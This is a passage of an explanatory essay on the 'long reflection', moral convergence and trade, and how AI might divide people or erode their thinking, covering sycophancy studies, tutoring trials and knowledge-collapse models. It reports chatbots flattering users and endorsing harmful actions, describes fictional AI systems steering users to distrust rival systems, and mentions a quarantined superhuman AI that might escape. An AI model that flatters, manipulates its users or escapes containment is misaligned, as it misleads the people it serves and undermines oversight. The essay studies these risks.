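The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want people to do the reflecting themselves. Ord's book *The Precipice*, which *What is existential security* quotes at length, proposes three phases: reaching safety, the *long reflection*, and achieving humanity's potential. Safety means the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low, which is a demanding standard. A civilisation that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk every year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999^1000) and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. To have a 90% chance of lasting ten thousand years, it would have to cut the annual risk to about one in 95,000.

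*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of the idea. In one interview he imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, without settling other stars or committing civilisation to any one direction. In another he suggests a million years. He thinks a species that may last for billions of years has time to wait. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same share as seven hours out of an eighty-year life. He urges this much care because Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery, and he thinks people today probably hold some views that are just as bad.

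MacAskill would give AI a limited role in this reflection. He has some sympathy for the view that there is a moral truth to find, but he calls it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. The systems would supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the judgments. People might hand over that task gradually over a very long time, if at all. MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, also proposes experiments in living. According to the extracts in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, cultures would stay diverse, and fairly free migration would give some evidence of which societies are better to live in.

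MacAskill's more recent proposal has no timetable. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines its title term as a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with aiming at a fixed utopia, which later generations usually find appalling, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom. A society with no agreed destination still benefits from wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars, much as a teenager with no career plan benefits from an education. MacAskill also wants the society to keep its options open and arrange its debates so that better arguments win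 over time. He calls this list provisional, and the last condition is probably the hardest to meet.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said AI should help people reflect on their values but shouldn't tell them that Kant was right. He also expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems whose character a few companies determine. Those companies would then influence humanity's reflection long before anyone declared that a period of reflection had begun.

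| | Who reflects | For how long | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI's model of everyone alive | No waiting period, since the AI predicts the outcome | Works out the answer and acts on it |
| Long reflection | Living people, perhaps ten billion at a time | Centuries or more (Ord), or 10,000 to a million years (MacAskill) | Supplies arguments and experiences for people to judge |
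| Viatopia | Society, through its debates and institutions | No set period | Helps people reflect without promoting a doctrine |

### Whether careful thinkers would agree

These plans would be easier to carry out if reflection led people to the same conclusions. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that a correct view exists. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, concludes that widespread, accurate and motivating agreement on the good is unlikely, even without catastrophe or tyranny.

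The argument for a long reflection assumes that a very good future is a narrow target. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. A future's value could depend on several factors that multiply together. If there are five and each reaches 80% of its best level, the future gets only 33% of the possible value (0.8^5). So to reach a mostly great future, people would have to agree on nearly everything that matters.

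They then argue that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. People with very different outlooks all favour health and wealth because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might design a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who thinks satisfied desires matter might find nearly worthless because the person living it hardly wants anything. Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

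People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up far apart after much more of it. The groups that used the Habermas Machine did move closer together, but they discussed ordinary public policy for a short time, so the result doesn't show that people would converge over a long period of moral reflection.

Past moral progress doesn't justify the hope either. Liberal values may have spread more because of which countries industrialised first or won wars than because people grew wiser. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do either.

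Superintelligent advisers would remove factual errors and faulty inferences, but people who start with different values, or different ideas of how to reflect, could still reach different conclusions without making any mistakes. Many also wouldn't act on their conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is choosing a birthday present for their partner and suspects that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money differently. That person will probably still buy the present.

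The final part of the argument depends on whether *moral realism* is true, meaning that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. If it is, the truth may strike most people as alien, and knowing it might not change what they do. People may avoid learning inconvenient moral truths if moral beliefs automatically motivate them, or accept those truths and carry on as before if they don't. If realism is false, an accurate view can only mean the view someone would hold after reflecting in the way they prefer, and nothing makes different people's reflections converge. Even two people who conclude that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of countless unfamiliar experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

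The argument is stronger if moral realism is false. If realism is true, the argument relies heavily on the assumption that the correct moral view would fail to motivate people. Equal rights for women would have seemed alien to most societies five hundred years ago, but a great many people now firmly believe in them. Moorhouse and MacAskill could answer that women were able to argue for themselves. The assumption that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly ideal is more doubtful, because if a future can be nearly ideal while people still disagree about a good deal, incomplete agreement does little harm.

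### Two communities and a hen farm

Suppose the communities on opposite banks of a river must jointly decide whether to allow a farm with 100,000 hens. After careful study, with good AI advisers, they agree on all the facts. Hens feel distress, and each would suffer about 500 hours of it a year, for a total of 50 million hours. The cheap eggs would benefit people as much as sparing them 20,000 hours of similar distress. But people on the east bank count an hour of a hen's distress as one hundredth of a human hour, while people on the west bank count it as one hundred-thousandth.

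| | Harm to hens, in human hours | Benefit to people, in human hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| East bank | 500,000 | 20,000 | Refuse the farm |
| West bank | 500 | 20,000 | Allow the farm |

Truth-seeking would already have achieved a lot by this point. Some people on the west bank may have started out believing that hens feel nothing, and some on the east bank that nobody would miss the eggs. An adviser could correct both beliefs and point out inconsistencies. For example, a westerner who counts a dog's distress as one fiftieth of a person's has to say what makes dogs so different from hens. If she can't, she has made a mistake that she can recognise herself, though she could correct it by caring either more about hens or less about dogs.

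More facts of this kind are unlikely to change either verdict. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 25 before the east bank accepted the farm, and by a factor of 40 before the west bank refused it. A moral realist would object that the communities haven't agreed on all the facts, because how much a hen's distress matters is also a fact, and at least one side has it wrong. But no survey or brain scan would show which side. An anti-realist would say there is nothing left to discover. Either way, the two sides know exactly what they disagree about, so they can bargain over it.

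### Trade and threats

Larger barns might cut the hens' distress by 90%, but the west bank would lose 3,000 hours' worth of benefit. The west bank values the improvement at 450 hours, so it would be 2,550 hours worse off overall. The east bank values the same improvement at 450,000 hours. If it compensates the west bank with something worth between 2,550 and 450,000 hours, both communities are better off by their own standards. This is *moral trade*, an exchange that at least one side makes because it thinks the world will be better for it. The hens benefit only because the people who care about them have something to offer in return.

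Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade of this kind is the most promising route to a mostly great future. For example, if most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments for and against convergence and trade, he now puts it at 5–10%.

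Trade works best between people who want different things. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods. Each has more to gain from trading with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment, than from trading with the other. If several groups all wanted as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, they would have little to exchange. Enormous wealth might make such wants more common, because people who have satisfied their ordinary desires would turn to desires that can never be satisfied, such as the desire for ever more shrines to themselves. The very rich are not especially generous even now. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn.

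Threats could undo these gains. Once the west bank knows how much its neighbours care about hens, it could demand payment by threatening to build a second, crueller farm that it doesn't want. If they refuse and it carries out the threat, the hens suffer and neither side benefits. If they pay, they have less to spend on everything else they value. Better information helps extortionists as well as traders, because both need to know what the other side cares about.

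Even a few such threats could greatly reduce the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. MacAskill tentatively gives harms such as suffering four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. Suppose people spend 5% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 95% perfectly. If harms have four times the weight, the future keeps 75% of its possible value (0.95 − 4 × 0.05). If they have ten times the weight, it keeps 45%, which is too little to count as mostly great.

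Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they haven't studied threats closely. Researchers publish little about threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. The obvious remedy is a legal system that reliably prevents extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure everyone would accept one or that it would last. Trade could also fail if a handful of people held all the power, since the correct moral view might have no supporters among them, or if a majority banned what a minority valued most.

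### Would it need a world government?

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), Robin Hanson objects to the waiting itself. He argues that small local choices tend to move in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Because nobody decides on these changes, people can't simply agree to postpone them. Stopping them for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such control should be called "world government".

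He also fears that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values could come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change. If fifty groups each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing to move on, all fifty would agree only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). They could vote again later, but by then more people might have grown fond of the arrangement.

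Hanson debated this with readers in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion. Some replied that the alternatives were worse, because without a pause humanity might die out or let economic competition erase most of what it values. Another noted that most of history was extremely static by modern standards, so people can evidently live in a static society. Hanson said he would choose an unconstrained "age of em", his imagined future in which minds copied onto computers compete in a fast economy, over an endless long reflection. He also doubted that any limits people chose after reflecting would improve such an age.

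The most useful reply was that the plan could permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that whether a change can be reversed depends on how much cost and coordination one allows. If there is no limit on either, perhaps only extinction is irreversible, and the rule forbids almost nothing.

A narrower ban looks more practical than the one Hanson attacks. Governments might manage to stop people from settling other stars without also trying to control music, religion or family life. One reader suggested a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful AI. But a narrow ban doesn't answer Hanson's point about drift. After three centuries, unplanned change would have shaped the values of the people doing the reflecting. Some technologies would also be very hard to hold back. As another reader observed, nobody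 is likely to fund Alzheimer's research and then forbid people to live past 120 while philosophers decide whether an ageless society is desirable.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a pause might also make people worse at thinking. Groups that misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce, and engineering rewards clear reasoning. Without growth, people compete for shares of a fixed total, and one way to win a larger share is to produce moral propaganda saying you deserve it. The essay argues for reflection alongside economic growth and space settlement. It acknowledges that the long reflection's supporters may not intend to stop growth, and its warning about propaganda is sensible. But competition mainly tests beliefs about what works, so it doesn't show whether the east bank or the west bank is right about hens. It rewarded factory farming, which did not exist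 in 1900 and by 2025 was part of a system that killed more than 70 billion land animals a year.

### What AI would have to understand first

Supporters of a long reflection want to leave the hardest questions to wiser successors. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, thinks people exaggerate how much this protects us. He argues that careful and open-minded successors would avoid most disasters anyway. The greater danger is that something irreversible happens before such people are in charge, and a plan to let them decide later does nothing to prevent that.

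Leaving the questions to AI has a similar weakness. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that AI systems could excel at everything people can test and still make a catastrophic choice, because they lack a sound view of what counts as a catastrophe. He uses the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define a catastrophic mistake but that no test can clearly show to be right or wrong.

| Topic | Questions an AI would need a view on |
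|---|---|
| Philosophical method | Which intuitions deserve trust? When is a change of mind progress, and when is it drift or manipulation? |
| Rational belief | What should one believe before there is much evidence? Do beliefs need exact probabilities? |
| What exists | Are physical things basic, or mathematical structures? What exactly is the agent making a choice? |
| Unawareness | How should one decide when there are important outcomes that nobody has thought of? |
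| Limited thinking | How far should a mind with limited time and computing power imitate an ideal one? |
| Anthropics | What can observers infer about the world from the fact that they exist and see what they see? |
| Decision theory | What counts as making a decision, and what makes one rational? |
| Uncertainty about standards | What should one do when unsure which rules of belief or value are right? |

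Most of his examples concern *acausal trade*, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate by predicting how the other reasons. Suppose an AI estimates a 21.3% chance that superintelligences in some distant region make decisions much as it does. It trusts this figure because the same methods produced good Brier scores on ordinary forecasts. But it will never learn how the distant superintelligences reason, so it needs another reason to think its record on elections and share prices applies to them. Asking copies of itself to reflect would not settle the question, because the copies start from the same assumptions.

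DiGiovanni concludes that people can't leave all of this to AI, because the attitudes of the first systems they rely on will shape what later systems decide. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty with his starting program, which had to be good enough to recognise its own faults. An AI could leave itself room to improve by promising to do whatever the wisest version of itself would have wanted, but it would have to define "wisest". If its definition required keeping its present way of assigning probabilities, the promise would bind it to that method even if it later concluded that the method was mistaken.

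## How AI could leave people divided or worse at thinking

A long reflection only works if people can still change their minds. In a piece of speculative fiction from 2025, Gooen describes a future in which most people no longer can. The AI systems in his story broadly do what people want, but people choose systems that suit their politics and then believe what those systems tell them, which leads to epistemic lock-in.

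### Gooen's rival reasoning systems

By 2028, each American political camp has its own AI system for reasoning about the world. Donald Trump's supporters typically use DR-MAGA (DR stands for "DeepReasoning"), the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT, which has the biases of a fairly normal citizen. Consulting firms sell managers systems that give confident answers with fancy graphics and help companies avoid liability for their decisions.

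The most accurate system, DR-BAYSIAN, is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Hedge funds and some technical academics use it. Few people care that it does best in evaluations, and many hate it for its controversial views. DR-MAGA has also become very good at making its own users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

In the story, users give DR-MAGA money to bet for them against DR-BAYSIAN, which has its own backers. Betting ought to help, because people with false beliefs should lose money to people with true ones. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its lead shrinks as all the systems come to agree about precise events in the near future.

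The bets then stop showing which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose a river has a 70% chance of flooding this year. DR-BAYSIAN forecasts 70% and DR-MAGA forecasts 50%, so DR-BAYSIAN buys a contract from DR-MAGA for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the river floods. DR-BAYSIAN gains 10 cents on average. Once DR-MAGA also forecasts 70%, there is no price at which both expect to profit, and neither has a better record than the other on new questions of this kind.

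The camps still disagree about everything the bets don't cover. The systems that used to lose bets develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or unimportant, or in which the main claims are extremely hard to test. DR-MAGA could forecast floods perfectly and still tell its users that a secret group profits from every flood, and that the lack of evidence proves how careful the group is. Brier scores can't detect this either, because they can only be calculated for questions that eventually get an answer.

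Because committed users will probably never leave, some systems then race to recruit everyone else. If it costs $50 to win over an undecided person and $2,000 to win over a committed one, a million-dollar campaign can gain 20,000 undecided people or 500 committed ones. Gooen compares this to religions competing for the last agnostics. Eventually almost everyone with significant wealth has settled on a system and lets it manage that wealth. The systems trade with one another over what to do with the rest of the reachable universe. This looks like the trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for, except that many of the parties are badly wrong about the facts. Gooen suspects that beliefs change values more than values change beliefs, so he thinks people who worry about locking in bad values should worry more about locking in bad beliefs.

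Some early steps towards division have already happened. The *AI Pandering* audit found that chatbots shift towards a user's politics. Many people also choose a fact-checking chatbot from their own political side when they can. Nobody has yet shown an AI system teaching its users to distrust other AI systems, though warnings about political bias make people less open to a model's arguments.

Permanent lock-in is less plausible. In the 2024 experiments, even people who had built their worldview around a conspiracy theory changed their minds a little after a short conversation with a chatbot. To stay locked in, Gooen's committed users would have to avoid such conversations for decades. They might well do so, since their own AI system would be advising them against it. Gooen leaves open how much of an advantage honest systems will have, and the conspiracy experiments found no clear advantage.

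### "Hall of Mirrors"

Future of Life Institute's *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?* (2023) introduces "Hall of Mirrors", a world invented by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith in which companies are mainly responsible for dividing people. The world won third place in the contest that produced "Peace Through Prophecy". By 2045, people live in separate media bubbles and can't agree on what is real. In the largest bubble, in China, AI systems watch people closely and help them show gratitude to their parents in the prescribed way. Hundreds of millions of people elsewhere are trapped in pornographic worlds.

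In his Future of Life Institute interview, Vassar said that people's choices would depend almost entirely on which products reached them first, starting in childhood. Parents who understand technology could steer a child into a bubble that would then hardly change. Unlike the undecided adults Gooen describes, these children may never hear from several sides before they settle on their views.

The interviewer asked why AI didn't help people agree on facts when it could. Vassar replied that AI would help people pursue whatever goals its designers wanted them to have, mostly ones that involved consuming products. Facts also become harder to check. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich, and startups buy those records to find investors.

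Life is otherwise comfortable. Medicine is much better, children learn at least four times as fast, and even exploitative bubbles try to keep people healthy enough to go on receiving government benefits. In both stories, comfort makes the problem harder to notice. In Gooen's, every system gets near-term facts right, so short-term decisions are excellent and people rarely suffer a practical failure that would make them doubt their system.

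Vassar considers "Hall of Mirrors" close to the best case. He gives a more than 70% chance that such a society would fall apart well before reaching this point. If it got that far, he expects it would last a long time unless the one superhuman AI, which its makers keep in quarantine, escaped. These are one writer's guesses, but they suggest that a divided society may be too unstable for its divisions to become permanent.

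### Flattery

People who share the same facts can still become more foolish, and flattery is the best-documented way for AI to cause this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or was considering. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did.

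The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a signature. The Decoder describes a milder case in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

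Two neighbours who have both behaved badly might each ask a chatbot about their quarrel. If the chatbot sides with each of them 51% of the time, independently, there is a 26% chance (0.51²) that both will hear they were right.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had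 been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

People trusted the advice less when they knew it came from AI than when they believed a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher, were 13% more likely to say they would return to the flattering model, and often called it "objective" or "fair". This is direct evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that users will prefer honest models, at least when the question is whether the user behaved well.

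The experiments had no comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical model making people humbler than they would otherwise have been. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The "dependence" in the title refers to what people said about using the model again, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether they did.

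Research has established that many models flattered their users, that one conversation changed what people thought and intended, and that people liked being flattered. The idea that months of flattery make someone permanently worse at admitting mistakes is still conjecture. Cheng and colleagues think that training models on users' ratings has probably already made them more flattering, and that developers have little reason to stop. That seems likely, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test whether flattery extends from private quarrels to public decisions, such as when a minister asks an AI system whether her housing plan is sound.

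### Loss of skill

Even an AI system that never flatters anyone could make people worse at thinking by doing their thinking for them. Most of the evidence comes from students, who regularly take exams without AI.

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment on high-school mathematics. According to Live in the Future, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam once they lost access. Students with a version designed for tutoring did 127% better in practice and no worse in the exam. Those who used the ordinary chatbot may not have noticed that they were learning less. *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that students often overestimate what they have learned from AI because they mistake finishing a task easily for understanding it.

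A larger trial from October 2026 had worse results for AI. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI study assistant to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. It also lowered participation in online activities such as discussions and quizzes by 0.90 standard deviations. In the full sample, which also included comparisons between similar courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, though this result is less certain.

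About 74% of the students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the whole effect came through the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a typical student into the bottom 1% of the class, which is not believable. Perhaps the official assistant encouraged students to use other chatbots, or the two groups of 15 instructors differed by chance in how they taught and graded. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its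 tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. The trial is therefore a reason to be cautious about handing out such tools, but it is poor evidence that using AI harms people's thinking.

In other trials, students learned more with AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, which together had 7,200 students, and randomly chose which classes would start using them first. The tools included practice partners, simulated business negotiations and coaches that asked questions. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations in a comparison of classes and by 0.32 in a comparison of students. Bastani and another researcher from the high-school experiment also worked on this trial.

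Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the tools. They may be right, but the trial was too small to distinguish good designs from bad ones, and teachers who spend weeks rethinking a course may improve it in other ways. The true gain could also be tiny, since the plausible range for the class-level effect is 0.02 to 0.51. Nearly all the courses were in applied science, technology and mathematics.

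Several experiments found gains with less effort from teachers. In an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found that access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors with little guidance helped people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, as much as human tutors did. *One Click Away* found smaller gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where an AI tutor coached pupils through remedial mathematics.

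One popular explanation for the mixed results is that AI helps when it makes students do the work. The high-school experiment fits this explanation, and so does Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' (2026) *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, in which the most encouraging results on a later test came when students used AI as part of a routine of practising each exercise until they mastered it. But Fischer and colleagues found that students who could use the tutor from the start did 0.21 standard deviations better than students who first had to read by themselves, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

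Jing Liu also led a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona had access to. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week did better in year-end tests, though they may have been more motivated already. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Liu wanted the two studies to come out together to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad".

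Teachers can also rely on AI too much. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) covers a randomised trial suggesting that AI-assisted teaching could undermine learning. Students also found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

All these trials measure how well students learn a subject. The larger fear is that adults will lose judgement they already have, and the evidence for that is thin. In one laboratory study, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connected brain activity, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later wrote without help, they did worse than people who had never used the model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) calls this weak evidence, because the study was small and short and neuroscientists dispute what the brain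 measurements mean.

Most of the trials also gave students AI as a tutor during time set aside for learning. Outside such trials, people often use AI to save time rather than to learn, as when a student has a chatbot write an essay. That kind of use could be much more harmful than the use tested in the trials. But people might also sensibly give up a skill, as most gave up long division, and spend the time on something harder. Researchers would have to follow working adults for years, and test them without AI, to learn which of these outcomes is more common.

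### The shared stock of knowledge

Some writers worry that collective knowledge could suffer when everyone relies on good AI. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers discourage people from understanding why the answers are true. An engineer who reliably gets the right flood level from an AI system, but no longer knows how to calculate it, can't explain the figure to a court or notice if the system used an old map. Better AI would make flattery less of a problem, but on Hila's argument it would make this loss of understanding worse.

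Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build an economic model around a similar worry. They distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor needs both the principles of disease and the facts about one patient. When she works hard on a difficult diagnosis, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. If an AI system gives her the diagnosis, it saves her the effort, but she adds nothing to that general knowledge.

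In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model, the stock of general knowledge loses a fixed share each year, as people forget or knowledge goes out of date, and gains whatever people's efforts add. If the stock is 80 units and loses 5% a year, people must add 4 units a year to keep it steady. The table uses invented numbers for the benefits of AI advice at three levels of accuracy, and counts each missing unit of knowledge as a loss of 0.2.

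| AI's accuracy | Units people add each year | Stock in the long run | Gain from better advice | Loss from a smaller stock | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 70 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| High | 1.5 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

AI with medium accuracy does the most good here, because the most accurate AI makes people stop contributing. The better advice would help from the first day, but the damage would arrive slowly. Ten years after people cut their contribution to 1.5 units, the stock of general knowledge would still be about 60. In the full model, a shrinking stock also makes further effort less worthwhile, so under some conditions people stop making the effort and general knowledge eventually disappears.

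This result depends on how far people cut back. If people with the most accurate AI still added 3.5 units a year, the net benefit would be 16 and the most accurate AI would be the best. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this response, and that it probably differs between fields. Professional standards or curiosity might keep doctors working on hard cases even when AI could give them the answers.

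They also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption looks weak after a year in which AI solved a famous mathematics problem with a proof people could read. It may hold better for knowledge gained by working with patients or rivers. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats the people in each generation as identical and assumes that generations don't overlap. But older people who learned a subject before AI can still teach it, and some people will study it because they enjoy it. This might slow or stop the decline, depending on whether younger people want to learn from older ones.

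The best evidence for the first step comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access. Programmers were still solving problems, but privately, where nobody else could learn from the answers. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the reasoning may have moved to company websites and private chats, in which case knowledge has become harder to see but hasn't necessarily shrunk.

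Something similar may be happening in classrooms. In the Maryland trial, students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say they asked instructors fewer questions. In Li and colleagues' trial, where learning improved, one instructor noticed fewer emails and office-hour visits. When a student asks a chatbot instead of asking in class, classmates who were too shy to ask the same question don't hear the answer.

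The later steps are conjecture. Nobody has shown that a society's general knowledge has fallen because of AI, or that AI advice has become less reliable as a result. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) speculates that people may contribute less to shared knowledge. It also warns that collective memory could change if people ask chatbots about past events instead of piecing them together in conversation. Family stories like the farmers' memory of the flood could disappear this way.

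According to MIT, the drastic remedy in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model is for governments to suspend the use of AI agents while people rebuild the stock of knowledge, then permanently cap AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically impossible. It would also be hard to defend to a patient who received a worse diagnosis so that doctors would keep thinking. Helping people pool what they know is a better remedy in the same model, because it raises welfare without making AI worse. But pooling everything in one place may be unwise, because Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find in another model that replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

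### Good information for the few

These losses could affect some people more than others. Forethought raises the possibility of a well-informed elite and a confused public, which could come about without a conspiracy. In Gooen's story, hedge funds pay for DR-BAYSIAN while most people use something cheaper and more agreeable. In "Hall of Mirrors", the best doctors use AI heavily, and mainly other top doctors know who they are.

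An elite may also have a reason to keep the public ignorant. Suppose a house on a flood plain has a one in thirty chance of flooding each year, and a flood would do $150,000 of damage. The average loss is $5,000 a year, but buyers who believe the chance is one in three hundred allow for only $500. A developer who knows the true risk can sell them houses for far more than they would pay if they knew it too, and would lose money if the buyers' AI assistants corrected them. The developer doesn't have to lie if those assistants already tell buyers what they want to hear.

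So far there is little sign that price keeps good AI from the public. A forecast close to a human expert's can cost about eight dollars. The rich would more likely gain an advantage from private data, or from knowing which system to trust and when to ignore it. Education could add to that advantage. In the Maryland trial, the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't gone to college, though Bartanen's doubts about the main result apply to this one too.

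If Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar are right, an elite with private AI could have trouble keeping its advantage. The AI would draw on the same general knowledge as everyone else's, so its advice would get worse as the public stopped adding to that knowledge. The elite could pay its own researchers to replace what was lost, but a public that had stopped learning would produce fewer researchers.

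## What daily life in a wiser world might be like

Most writers who imagine a wiser society describe its institutions and say little about an ordinary day in it. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding Competition*, which produced "Peace Through Prophecy", is a partial exception because it asked entrants how people in 2045 were finding fulfilment. Entrants could be as hopeful as they liked, so their passages on daily life show what they would enjoy, which may differ from what they expect.

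### Ordinary life in the imagined worlds

Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, describes people rich enough not to need jobs. Ambitious people design new cities or fusion plants, and expert building crews fly between sites by private jet. Many others earn money from hobby-like work, such as hosting parties, racing sailing boats or helping to run their town. In Europe, software steers nearly every transaction towards social connection and daily fulfilment, which would first require a definition of fulfilment. Small towns advertise for newcomers who share a religion or a love of surfing.

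In the Future of Life Institute interview about this world, the speakers wondered about a child who grows up in the surfing town and hates the water. They also admitted that the story can sound as if everyone sits in meetings all day. They hoped governing would become more like talking to a roommate about who takes out the rubbish.

In Holly Oatley's second short story for the entry, government staff look back on the Flash Crash War, when they insisted that people double-check the machines. She had in mind Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a warning of nuclear attack as a false alarm. Oatley also admires Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed*, in which Le Guin invented the society she would most like to live in and then showed who would be unhappy there.

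The table compares this world with Forethought's clearer world and the two divided ones. Its last column is mostly inference.

| World | An ordinary day | What people can find out | What might bother them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's clearer world | Much like today, with notes and track records beside many claims | Most things that anyone can check | Constant correction |
| "Peace Through Prophecy" | Paid hobbies and local government | What traders expect a law to do | Meetings, and towns built around other people's tastes |
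| Gooen's rival AI systems | Comfortable, with an AI system managing money and opinions | Facts about the near future | Very little |
| "Hall of Mirrors" | Good health and absorbing entertainment | Whatever their media bubble contains | Often very little |

The divided worlds might well be more pleasant to live in day to day. People in all four worlds could feel well informed, and would notice a difference mainly when they tried to check something that mattered to them.

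### The news, and a quarrel about a flood

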